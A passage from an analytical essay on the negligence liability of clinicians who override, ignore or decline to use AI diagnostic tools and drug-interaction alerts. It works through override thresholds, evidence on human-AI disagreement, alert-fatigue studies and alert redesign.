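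A competent patient can refuse surgery even when an AI system is right about the disease, and a clinician who respects an informed refusal has not been careless. But the refusal has to be the patient's. Under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), English doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. A surgeon who rejects a recommendation without telling the patient, because patients of that age usually decline operations, has made the choice for the patient.

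Because of these objections, an overseer has no automatic duty to defer. But deferring may still have been the only reasonable choice on the facts, depending on how likely the recommendation was to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

### The override threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is right, given everything the clinician knows, including the clinician's own examination. Let *F* be the harm of following a wrong recommendation and *V* the harm of overriding a right one. Following does harm only when the recommendation is wrong, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Overriding does harm only when the recommendation is right, so its expected harm is *p* × *V*. Overriding is the better choice when

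*p* × *V* < (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* < *F* / (*F* + *V*).

Suppose the AI flags a bleed and half its flags are false. Following a false flag means a needless night in hospital, and overriding a true one is five times as harmful. The radiologist should then override only if *p*, the probability that the flag is true, is below 1 / (1 + 5), or 1/6. Before looking at the scan, the radiologist should put *p* at 0.5, which is far too high to justify an override.

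The radiologist then reads the scan and sees no bleed. How much this lowers *p* depends on the radiologist's sensitivity (the share of real bleeds detected) and specificity (the share of clear scans read as clear). Let both be 90%. Of 1,000 flagged scans, 500 have a bleed, and the radiologist misses 50 of them. The other 500 are clear, and the radiologist reads 450 of them as clear. The radiologist therefore reads 500 flagged scans as clear, and 50 of those have a bleed. This lowers *p* to 0.10, which is below the threshold, so the override is reasonable.

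If the radiologist's sensitivity is 70% and the specificity is unchanged, the radiologist misses 150 of the bleeds. Of the 600 scans the radiologist reads as clear, 150 contain a bleed, so *p* is 0.25 and the override is not reasonable. The break-even sensitivity is 82%.

The harm weights here are illustrative, and changing them can change whether an override is justified. If overriding a true flag were 20 times as harmful as following a false one, the threshold would fall to 1/21, and even the radiologist with 90% sensitivity should not override. For a dying patient who would refuse surgery anyway, the two harms might be equal, and the threshold would be one half. The patient's wishes therefore affect the calculation through *F* and *V* and give no reason to doubt the AI's accuracy.

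The calculation also assumes that the radiologist's errors and the software's are independent, which they may not be. An artefact that causes the software to err can also mislead a radiologist, and a radiologist who has already seen the software's mark is not giving a separate opinion. A radiologist's failure to see a bleed is stronger evidence against the flag than the calculation assumes if the software detects mostly large, obvious bleeds, but much weaker evidence if it is detecting very faint ones.

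The standard of care is objective, so radiologists cannot excuse a missed bleed by pointing to their own poor record. But trainees who know they miss bleeds that their colleagues catch have less reason to trust their own judgment that a scan is clear, and more reason to ask for help before dismissing the AI's flag.

Asking a colleague for help can do less harm than either following or overriding the AI. Suppose the colleague reads the scan with 95% sensitivity and specificity, again independently, and the radiologist acts on the colleague's answer. In the table, one unit of harm is one needless night in hospital.

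| Chance the flag is right | Expected harm of following | Expected harm of overriding | Expected harm after a colleague's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.10 |

At *p* = 0.10, overriding is better than following, but a colleague's reading prevents most of the remaining harm. The reading is worth getting if its burden is less than 0.43 times that of a needless night. A radiologist can therefore be careless for overriding without getting that reading, even when *p* is below the override threshold.

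### Which overrides turn out to be right

Studies that count disagreements between clinicians and AI give rough real-world values for *p*. The most useful number is the share of correct flags among those where the clinician saw nothing.

When an AI flags a fracture that radiologists do not report, the AI is often right. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026) compared an AI with radiologists who could consult it if they wished. Both were 96.5% accurate per patient, but the counts per fracture imply that the AI flagged 88 findings that the radiologists did not report, and that 57 of these were real. Some of the radiologists may never have opened the AI's result, so these may not all have been deliberate overrides.

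*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a comparison from Singapore, recorded who was right at different levels of seniority. The shares below are calculated from the counts in these two studies and the one on brittle bones.

| Images and readers | AI positive, reader negative | AI right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma X-rays, radiologists with optional AI | 88 | 57 | 65% |
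| Mammograms, consultants | 236 | 157 | 67% |
| Mammograms, junior residents | 683 | 502 | 73% |
| X-rays of children with brittle bones, most of seven radiologists | 27 | 3 | 11% |

If a flag has a 65% chance of being right, overriding it makes sense only if following a false flag does nearly twice as much harm as dismissing a true one. That is hard to believe of a suspected fracture that a second look or another X-ray could settle. The mammography figures need more caution because more than one in ten of those readings involved a cancer, compared with about one in a hundred or less in ordinary screening. A much larger share of the AI's flags would therefore be false in ordinary screening.

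Brain bleeds show how much the answer can vary. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), the AI found 95.91% of bleeds but wrongly flagged 12.65% of clear scans. Radiologists found 98.91% of bleeds and wrongly flagged only 0.17% of clear scans. The AI detected all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed. Assuming one scan in ten shows a bleed, slightly more than half of the AI's flags are false, much as in the worked example. But once a radiologist has looked at a flagged scan and seen no bleed, *p*, the probability that the flag is correct, is only about 1%. Dismissing a true flag would have to be about a hundred times as harmful as following a false one for deferring to the AI to be the better choice.

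That still does not excuse skipping an easy check. If a second look would catch half of those remaining bleeds, it would find one bleed in every 200 such scans. This is the same rate as in the earlier Hand formula example, where the expected harm avoided by a second look far outweighed its burden.

Clinicians also override the AI by reporting something it did not flag. In the trauma study, radiologists reported 56 fractures that the AI had not, and 37 were real. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers five years of real decisions about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Later imaging was more likely to confirm the radiologists' judgment when they diagnosed a clot the AI had not detected than when they rejected one it had flagged. This suggests that rejecting a positive finding generally needs a better reason than adding one. Missing a finding is also often more harmful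 than raising a false alarm. If missing a bleed is five times as harmful as a false alarm, a radiologist should override a negative result once the chance that it is right falls below 5/6.

A wrong override is not always a breach. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), a large randomised trial, reporters dismissed positive AI findings in some patients who later turned out to have cancer. The researchers knew of only a few cases in which review showed a definite error by the reporter. Even very frequent disagreement can be harmless. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), the AI and the radiology report differed in some respect on 546 of 650 scans, and the specialist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report in all but two. That is one radiologist's opinion of other radiologists' work, which is weaker evidence than a later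 scan or biopsy, but a court would hear the same kind of evidence.

### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

If clinicians who have an AI's advice do worse than the AI alone, their overrides do more harm than good. The argument from statistical superiority therefore requires comparing the AI alone with clinicians who have its advice. Showing that the AI beats unaided clinicians doesn't establish whether overrides help or harm.

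*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 trial mentioned earlier, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians used a system that combined its opinion with theirs and showed where the two differed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and sources. The simulated consultations come from *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

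| Task | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Written cases, combined opinions | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | Not compared here |
| Simulated consultations | 62.3% | 74.6% | Not compared here |
| Fractures on trauma X-rays | Not compared here | 93.4% | 94.1% |

The GPT-4 trial is the best evidence for deference, because the model scored about 14 points higher than the physicians who used it. In the later trial with combined opinions, the gap was five to eight points and not statistically significant. The difference was under one point for fractures, and radiologists did far better than the AI on brain bleeds. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial of treatment decisions. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and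 did not necessarily outscore the model.

Written cases also favour the AI, because the physician gets only the same text as the model. The best grounds for an override are an old scan, a look at the patient and knowledge of local practice, and the physician has none of these. On the other hand, GPT-4 is now an old model, and a clinician's disagreement becomes less valuable as systems improve.

The evidence that clinicians should at least consider the advice is stronger. In the dermatology study, seeing the AI's answer led physicians to correct 110 of 215 wrong answers and to change 23 of 521 right answers to wrong ones. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it in 35% to 47% of cases after AI advice. An overseer who dismisses alerts by habit loses the chance to make such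 corrections.

People stick to their first opinion too often. Across ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in nearly two-thirds of those disagreements. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Accuracy improved when a second person, judging independently, broke the tie. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* (2026) likewise recommends further review or an MRI scan when the radiologist and AI disagree about a tumour's stage. In that study, they were right in 33 of the 35 cases where they agreed.

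These results best fit a legal duty to investigate further when the overseer disagrees with the AI. A radiologist who looks again, asks a colleague when the stakes justify it and still rejects the AI's flag has acted reasonably, even if the flag was right. It is unreasonable to keep to a first impression because it came first.

### Declining to use an AI at all

If clinicians could be negligent for overriding AI but not for failing to consult it, they would have a reason not to consult it. A radiologist who left the software switched off would have no flag that could be used against them in court, whereas one who overrode a flag would, despite having at least seen it.

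English lawyers now take this second kind of claim seriously. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a radiologist might face criticism for not using a system that is effective at finding tumours, especially if the decision does not withstand logical analysis. Under the test reported in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, professionals are judged against what a reasonable colleague of similar seniority in the same field ought to have done. The statement is not binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges.

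Berz accepts such a duty where a system has regulatory approval, endorsement from a body like NICE, and enough published information for clinicians to judge its scope and limits. Clinicians would then have to explain why they did not use it. Good reasons include the system being unavailable, the patient falling outside the group it was designed for, and the patient refusing. Unease about AI or a bad experience with it would not be enough.

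A claimant would still have to prove causation, which is harder if the clinician never used the AI. There is no record of the AI's finding, as there would be after an override, so someone has to reconstruct what it would have found and what a careful clinician would then have done. Reconstructing the finding may be simple for a fixed image reader, because an expert can run the stored scan through the same version. It may be harder for a language model, which may have changed since or may answer differently each time.

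In the United States, a physician who does not use AI is safest where custom sets the standard and most colleagues do not use it either. The classic authority against this defence of custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs without working radios. Whitney's edited text of the opinion records that only one line equipped its tugs with receivers, but the court did not wait for the others to do the same. "When some have thought a device necessary," Hand wrote, "at least we may say that they were right". Froomkin and colleagues rely on the case to argue that courts, despite their traditional deference to medical custom, will not let medicine lag behind superior diagnostic systems for long.

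It helped the barge owners' case that a suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. A patient would have to show something similar about medical AI, which is seldom as easy to adopt. Berz notes that the English health service lists 29 compliance steps for deploying medical AI, 20 of them legally necessary.

Hand also did not require tug masters to obey a forecast. One master took shelter because he had heard the morning's weather report and seen his barometer falling. A clinician who weighs an AI's answer against the patient's other results is in much the same position. *The T.J. Hooper* placed liability on the company that owned the tugs, which had supplied no receivers and left its crews to rely on private sets that did not work. The case is therefore better authority for suing a hospital that declined to install a cheap and reliable system than for suing the radiologist who had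 to work without one.

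## Alert fatigue and what high override rates say about fault

The override threshold is only useful to a clinician who reads the recommendation. A radiologist who gets a few AI flags in a shift has time to read them. A physician who prescribes drugs in a hospital may see ten or more warnings about one patient, most of them irrelevant, and after some months may close them without reading. If one of those warnings was right and the patient is injured, the patient's lawyer can simply argue that the physician was careless because they dismissed it. Researchers have reviewed enough overridden drug alerts to test whether dismissing a warning implies carelessness.

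### How dismissing warnings becomes a habit

Alert fatigue means paying less attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. Conventional drug alerts follow written rules that usually take little account of the patient. In *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (Kusterbeck, 2023), the informatics professor Dean Sittig gives the example of a skin cream that sets off an interaction warning meant for drugs taken by mouth. A physician who reads that warning sees that it doesn't apply and carries on. After a few hundred like it, the physician has learned that these warnings are seldom useful and closes them by habit, including a serious one that appears in the same box. A user could develop the same habit with an AI agent that asks for approval at every step.

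*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 cases from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul, drawn from 20 kinds of alert that physicians there often overrode. When checked against the patients' records, only 28 of the alerts, or 7.3%, were relevant to the patient. A physician who dismissed all of them unread would have been right more than nine times in ten. The physicians responded appropriately in 92.4% of cases, but they overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

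The most extreme recent figures come from an Alabama hospital. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts there in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. The rate barely varied with the recorded severity of the allergy, at 98.5% for alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for the rest.

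The high override rate could mean that clinicians had stopped reading the alerts. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past them. But the alerts were also poor. Fewer than one in ten concerned the same drug as the recorded allergy, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. A clinician who read every alert carefully might also have overridden nearly all of them, so the override rate alone cannot show whether clinicians used good judgment or none.

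### What the override studies found

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, meaning clinically justified regardless of what happened afterwards. The lowest rate of appropriate overrides was for warnings about drugs and kidney function, and the highest was for allergy warnings in outpatients.

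Some of the review's figures do not match the papers it draws on. The review attributes its 46.2% to *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018), but that paper's abstract gives 73.3% for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The lower figure may include other types of alert, such as suggestions to substitute a different drug, but the abstract gives no rate that includes them. Without the 46.2%, the review's lowest rate for a whole study would be 52.6%. The review also gives two override rates, 53.4% and 60%, for *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of interaction alerts in primary care. The 60% matches the abstract, which reports that clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. The review lists a third study at 89.4% in one table and 71.7% in another. These errors do not change the broad finding, but the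 ends of the range are not reliable enough to quote as exact.

Two studies from outside the United States, neither included in the review, found override rates within the review's range. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) reports that prescribers observed on cardiology wards at an English hospital overrode 69% of 199 alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

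The share of overrides judged appropriate varies much more. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, reviewed a newly installed commercial system and judged fewer than half of the overrides appropriate. The table compares their result with others, including an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues (2018).

| Study | Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
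|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Interactions, primary care | 60% | 68.2% |
| Nanji and colleagues | Several types, hospital inpatients | 73.3% | About 60% |
| Wong and colleagues | Five types, intensive care | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| Edrees and colleagues | Interactions, new commercial system | Nearly 96% | 45.4% |
| Park and colleagues | Often-overridden alerts, emergency department | 92.9% | 95.8% |

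The override rate is a poor guide to the quality of the overrides. Clinicians in the last two rows overrode almost equally often, yet reviewers approved of 45% of the overrides in one study and 96% in the other. In the primary care study, researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Even in that group, about two-thirds of the overrides were appropriate.

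Whether an override is appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, reviewers approved of 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% of overrides of allergy alerts, but only 2.2% of overrides of suggestions to change a drug because of poor kidney function. A hospital's overall override rate therefore gives either side in a lawsuit little evidence about the particular alert in the case.

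Whether a response to an alert was appropriate is a matter of judgment, and reviewers agree more in some studies than in others. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Those reviewers were mostly pharmacists and physicians who applied criteria fixed beforehand. In Seoul, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged responses to a system that did not record the reasons for them, and the kappa was only 0.28. Expert witnesses, like the Seoul reviewers, usually have no agreed checklist.

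### Overrides and harm in intensive care

The study by Wong and colleagues is more useful than most for questions of negligence because it tracked patients' outcomes. It covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston from July 2016 to April 2017. The software issued 24,231 alerts about doses, allergies, drug interactions, older patients and kidney function, and clinicians overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers reviewed 2,448 overrides of alerts chosen for their frequency and clinical importance. Two clinical pharmacists judged 81.6% of these overrides appropriate.

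Other reviewers, who did not know which overrides had been judged appropriate, looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries from a medicine. The reported rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 after appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

These rates need some unpacking. They count only overrides after which the patient received the drug, which happened 1,636 times. They also appear to be plain averages of five separate rates. Poly and colleagues report the rates by type:

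| Alert type | Events per 100, inappropriate overrides | Events per 100, appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Older patients | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |
| Plain average | 16.5 | 2.74 |

An average of this kind gives the 21 reviewed overrides of alerts about older patients the same weight as the roughly 1,800 overrides of interaction alerts. Some of the groups must have been tiny. For example, four events among 13 overrides would produce the 30.8. The whole sample had 56 events, or 3.4 per 100 overrides that led to the patient receiving the drug. The interaction figures, 11.4 against 2.0, are better to quote because they are based on far more cases, and they still show a nearly sixfold difference.

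The researchers also defined "event" broadly. Reviewers classed only four of the 56 as definitely caused by the drug. The other 52 could have had another cause. Delirium, for example, could have come from the illness itself. Thirty-six were a lengthened QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that signals a risk of dangerous rhythms. The researchers counted a reading above 500 milliseconds as an event even if the patient felt nothing. One patient, whose reading was already 535 on admission, received trazodone with an HIV drug that interacts with it, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the override was possibly related.

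The comparison is also partly circular, because the pharmacists considered the patient's pre-treatment QT reading when they judged an override, and patients who start with a long interval are the most likely to pass 500 ms. That partly explains why outcomes were so much worse after inappropriate overrides. The circularity matters less for judging negligence than for measuring the effect of overrides, because a careful prescriber would have looked at the same reading.

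### From a dismissed warning to a careless physician

These figures allow a rough test of the lawyer's argument. Suppose 1,000 patients receive a drug after a physician overrides an interaction alert, and 82% of the overrides are appropriate, as in the intensive care study. At that study's event rates, about 16 of the 820 patients with an appropriate override and about 21 of the 180 with an inappropriate one would have an adverse event.

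If a jury knows only that the physician dismissed the warning, the chance that the override was inappropriate is 18%. If the jury also knows that the patient had an adverse event, the chance rises to about 55%. The second figure matters here because lawsuits involve injured patients, and it is barely "more likely than not". The result depends on the hospital. If only 45.4% of overrides were appropriate, as Edrees and colleagues found, the chance after an adverse event would be 87%, assuming the same event rates.

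An override can be inappropriate without being negligent. The reviewers asked whether the decision was clinically justified, but negligence depends on whether the physician took reasonable care in making it. A physician may read a relevant alert, think about the patient and still make a mistake that other competent physicians would also have made. Another may close an irrelevant alert without reading it, which is careless even though the override is appropriate.

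The Hand formula only partly supports the argument, which defence lawyers might make, that nobody can read every alert with care. If careful reading had prevented every inappropriate override in the example, and the event rate for those patients had fallen to that of the others, there would have been about 17 fewer events per 1,000 alerts, or one fewer for every 59. At the $6 a minute used earlier, spending a minute on each of 59 alerts costs about $350. Careful reading is therefore worthwhile if the average event does more than $350 of harm, which seems likely even though many of the events were only abnormal readings.

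But the researchers chose alerts that they expected to matter. When nearly all alerts are noise, the formula gives a different result, and a physician can't tell whether an alert matters without reading it. Attention also declines over the day, so a physician probably catches more in a minute spent on the first alert than in a minute spent on the eightieth. The formula therefore supports a duty to read alerts that look serious or concern a dangerous drug, but it only weakly supports blaming a physician who skimmed the eightieth alert of a kind that had never mattered before.

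If colleagues override 98.9% of such alerts, the defence could also argue that the physician followed common practice, which a strict custom standard seems to protect. But the figure shows only that colleagues usually prescribe the drug anyway, and they may have had good reasons to in their own patients. An expert would have to say what competent colleagues do when the alert is relevant, which the override rate does not show.

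### Reasoned, habitual and hidden overrides

An override is reasoned if the clinician had a reason specific to the patient, and habitual if they dismissed the alert without considering it. The two can look identical in a hospital's computer log, which may record only that an alert appeared and that the clinician went ahead.

The time between an alert and its dismissal may help show whether the clinician read it. A dismissal within a second suggests not, although a clinician who has seen the same alert about the same patient ten times can recognise it that quickly and know why it doesn't apply. The patient's chart is better evidence. If the alert warned against combining two drugs, but the patient took both last year without trouble and the physician had that record open, the override was probably reasoned even if the physician didn't record a reason.

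Some overrides are logged as acceptances. In Seoul, based on the log, physicians seemed to have accepted 182 of the 382 alerts, because they had withdrawn the order. When Park and colleagues read the records, they found that physicians had often placed the same order for the same patient again within 48 hours. Counting these cases raised the number of overrides from 200 to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. An earlier log-based study by the same team had put the hospital's override rate at 61.9%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the later sample was of alerts that physicians often override, but studies that use only log data probably count too few overrides.

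A hidden override can look bad in court, as if the physician had tried to get around the warning without leaving a trace. But the Seoul alerts did not require any response, and a physician might withdraw an order, check a laboratory result and then place the order again, which would be good practice. A plaintiff's lawyer would need to find out what happened between the two orders.

Many systems allow or require clinicians to choose a reason for an override from a list. Poly and colleagues found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and the patient's previous tolerance of the drug. At the Alabama hospital, three stock phrases made up 87% of the reasons, and the most frequent was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". In the Boston study, only allergy alerts required a reason. Clinicians gave one for 28% of overridden interaction alerts, and two-thirds of those reasons were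 "will monitor".

A clinician who overrides an alert with the reason "will monitor" promises later care, and the rest of the record usually shows whether the clinician kept that promise. For example, the heart drug verapamil can raise blood levels of digoxin, another heart drug. If a physician overrides the interaction alert with "will monitor" and orders a digoxin level for the next morning, the entry is good evidence of care. If no one measures the level, the same entry hurts the defence, because it suggests that the physician knew of the risk and the precaution but did not take the precaution. The physician might answer that "will monitor" was just the quickest way to close the alert. That may well be true, but it amounts to admitting that the override was habitual.

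"Patient tolerated before" is easier to check, because the chart can be searched for earlier doses without a reaction. It can still be wrong. Poly and colleagues describe a clinician who gave this reason for overriding an allergy alert for the antibiotic vancomycin, and the patient then developed a rash.

Free-text notes are more useful than stock phrases. Sittig told Kusterbeck that the record should show that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and decided what to do. A clinician who turns out to be wrong has then made what Sittig calls "more of a judgment error than simple carelessness". This helps the clinician, but an error of judgment can still be a breach if no reasonable colleague would have made it. David Bates, a Harvard professor of medicine who has worked on many of the override studies, recommends recording why the advice does not suit the patient, for example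 that a woman flagged for a pregnancy test has had a hysterectomy. He also says emergency physicians may have to override warnings many times in a shift. Writing a proper note for each would take time from patients, so it makes sense to insist on one mainly when the stakes are high, as with a possible stroke.

### Why vendors warn too much

Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, argued that liability law contributes to excessive alerts. Software vendors include every interaction, however rare, because they fear being sued if they leave one out and a patient is injured. Unnecessary alerts do vendors little harm, since the burden of reading them falls on physicians. Physicians respond by ignoring alerts or turning them off, and the software records each warning they ignore. Greenberg and Ridgely called the result a "perverse equilibrium" that leaves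 patients, physicians and institutions worse off.

*Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) argues that a system that warns too often may be worse for a physician than no system, because the physician cannot pay attention to every warning and the system accumulates evidence of the ones they ignored. The paper calls this a "Catch-22". Hospitals often cannot fix the problem themselves, because some vendors' contracts forbid customers to change the severity levels of the warnings.

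The fear on both sides had little basis in actual cases. Ridgely and Greenberg searched two national databases of verdicts and settlements and found perhaps six to eight malpractice claims against physicians over drug interactions. A search of the same databases for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000 results. They found no appellate decision that depended on an interaction alert. The closest authorities were two Louisiana cases about printed warnings. By their account, a physician in these cases fell below the standard of care by not considering warnings in a standard drug reference book. They thought a court would be even more willing to find liability if the warning had appeared on the physician's screen.

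Over-warning may not even protect vendors. Ridgely and Greenberg point out that a patient could argue that a system with far too many warnings is useless for safety and therefore defective in design. If courts accepted that argument, vendors would face liability for excess warnings as well as missing ones, and would have less incentive to include everything. Vendors' lawyers presumably expect claims about excess warnings to be harder to prove. A missing warning is easy to point to after an injury, but a patient who complains of too many warnings has to show that the physician would have heeded the right one if there had been fewer others.

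### What malpractice claims show

Alerts appear to be a small part of malpractice litigation. The Doctors Company, a physician-owned US insurer, analysed 216 claims closed between 2010 and 2018 in which electronic health records contributed to an injury. According to MSMS's *Electronic Health Records Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits*, these were 1.1% of all the claims the insurer closed in that period, and the records were typically a contributing factor rather than the main cause. Such claims rose from seven in 2010 to an average of 22.5 a year in 2017 and 2018.

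Becker's Hospital Review reports that a missing or failed alert played a part in 7% of the 216 claims, which is about 15 claims in nine years. Troxel, in *System Dangers*, gives the same share for the insurer's earlier set of 97 claims. By comparison, clinicians at the one hospital Nanji and colleagues studied overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. The claims and the hospital study cover different physicians and partly different years, but the gap is so large that an override must very rarely lead to a claim.

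In *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits*, Ranum describes one of the insurer's cases, in which a physician meant to order 15 mg of morphine every eight hours but picked 200 mg from a drop-down menu that offered only those two doses. The patient took one dose with Xanax, a sedative, and spent the night in hospital. A dose warning is well suited to catching a slip like this, but only if the physician reads it.

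The newer data concern record-keeping in general. CRICO's *For the Record* (2024), from the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals, reports that documentation failures played a part in about 20% of malpractice cases closed each year over the past decade. PLUS's *The Hidden Liability in Your EMR* (2025), which draws on the same national claims data, reports that such failures more than double the odds that a case ends in a payment. Poor notes may go along with poor care, so better notes would not necessarily halve the payments. The figures still support Bates's advice to write down the reason for an important override, since a defendant without a note has to rely on memory and a log that records only the dismissal.

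### Redesigning the alerts

The most direct remedy is to remove alerts that are nearly always wrong. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had received the drug before. The lower figure is safer because it covers patients who received the drug after someone recorded the allergy, whereas an earlier dose might have caused the reaction. Using even the lower figure requires assuming that the patient tolerated the drug, which a record of a nurse giving a dose does not establish.

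Boston's experience shows how much tailoring matters. The hospital had adapted the alerts in its older software over many years. When it moved to a commercial system in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Reviewers had judged only 27% of overrides of kidney alerts in intensive care appropriate in the older system, but they judged 87.5% appropriate in the new one, largely because half of the overridden alerts concerned potassium and magnesium orders and had little clinical importance. The increase is better explained by the added unimportant alerts than by clinicians becoming more careful.

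Whoever chooses which alerts to remove takes on a legal risk. Greenberg and Ridgely therefore proposed that experts agree on a list of interactions worth a warning, and that professional societies and regulators endorse it. A vendor that left out a rare interaction could then cite the list in its defense. They also raised the idea of a legal safe harbor for physicians who use such systems, but doubted whether it would be prudent or practical. A list of drug pairs would ignore dose, even though an interaction can matter at one dose and not at another. Many alerts in Boston about simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, had the same problem because they ignored the dose limits in the guidelines.

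Sorting alerts by severity is less drastic, but a label alone does little. Edrees and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 87% of high-priority interaction alerts, compared with nearly 96% of all interaction alerts.

The steps clinicians must take to get past an alert seem to matter more. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 flagged prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The review system had three levels.

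| Level | What the physician had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The result for mandatory alerts is nearly true by definition, because the software does not issue the prescription until the physician changes it. The hospital also did not assign the levels at random. The study counted prescriptions stopped rather than injuries prevented, and stopping a prescription is a benefit only if the rule was right.

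The main objection to hard stops, which are alerts that cannot be overridden, is that they also block justified orders. Poly and colleagues recommend them for potentially harmful orders that trigger drug-interaction, kidney or older-patient alerts. Yet in the Boston study, 82% of overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate. Hard stops on all of those alerts would have blocked between four and five justified orders for every unjustified one. They would have done more good than harm only if an unjustified order was at least that many times as harmful as blocking a justified one. Hard stops make more sense for a short list of drug combinations that are almost never right, with a quick way to reach someone who can lift the block.

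Requiring physicians to give a reason has a mixed record. In Shanghai, only 3.06% of flagged prescriptions with a written reason were stopped, against 40.87% of those without one. Having to write a reason may still have influenced some physicians, since those who changed their minds could revise the prescription and had nothing to explain. A better design would connect the reason to an action, so that choosing "will monitor" for a digoxin interaction also orders the blood test. The physician would then have to cancel the test deliberately to skip the monitoring.

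A second reviewer can help too, if they have time. When Shanghai pharmacists disapproved of a flagged prescription, it was stopped in 63% of cases. But pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of flagged prescriptions, and the software released a prescription if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds.

Sometimes a system should issue more alerts. In April 2024 the Shanghai pharmacists corrected the dosing rule for a nasal spray used by children. The system had been flagging two to four such prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, physicians withdrew or changed 85% of the flagged prescriptions. The alert was specific, and the physician could fix the problem by correcting the dose. In the Boston study, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about older patients, and reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides they examined inappropriate. A physician who dismisses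 an alert from a system like that has much more to explain than one who dismisses a repeated allergy warning about a drug the patient took last week.

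## How jurors and medical experts judge the choice afterwards

Dismissing a warning rarely has legal consequences unless the patient is injured and sues. If a US case reaches trial, jurors who already know about the injury decide whether the physician was careless. Hardly any verdicts on medical AI exist, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge physicians in short written cases.

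### A chemotherapy dose and a lawsuit

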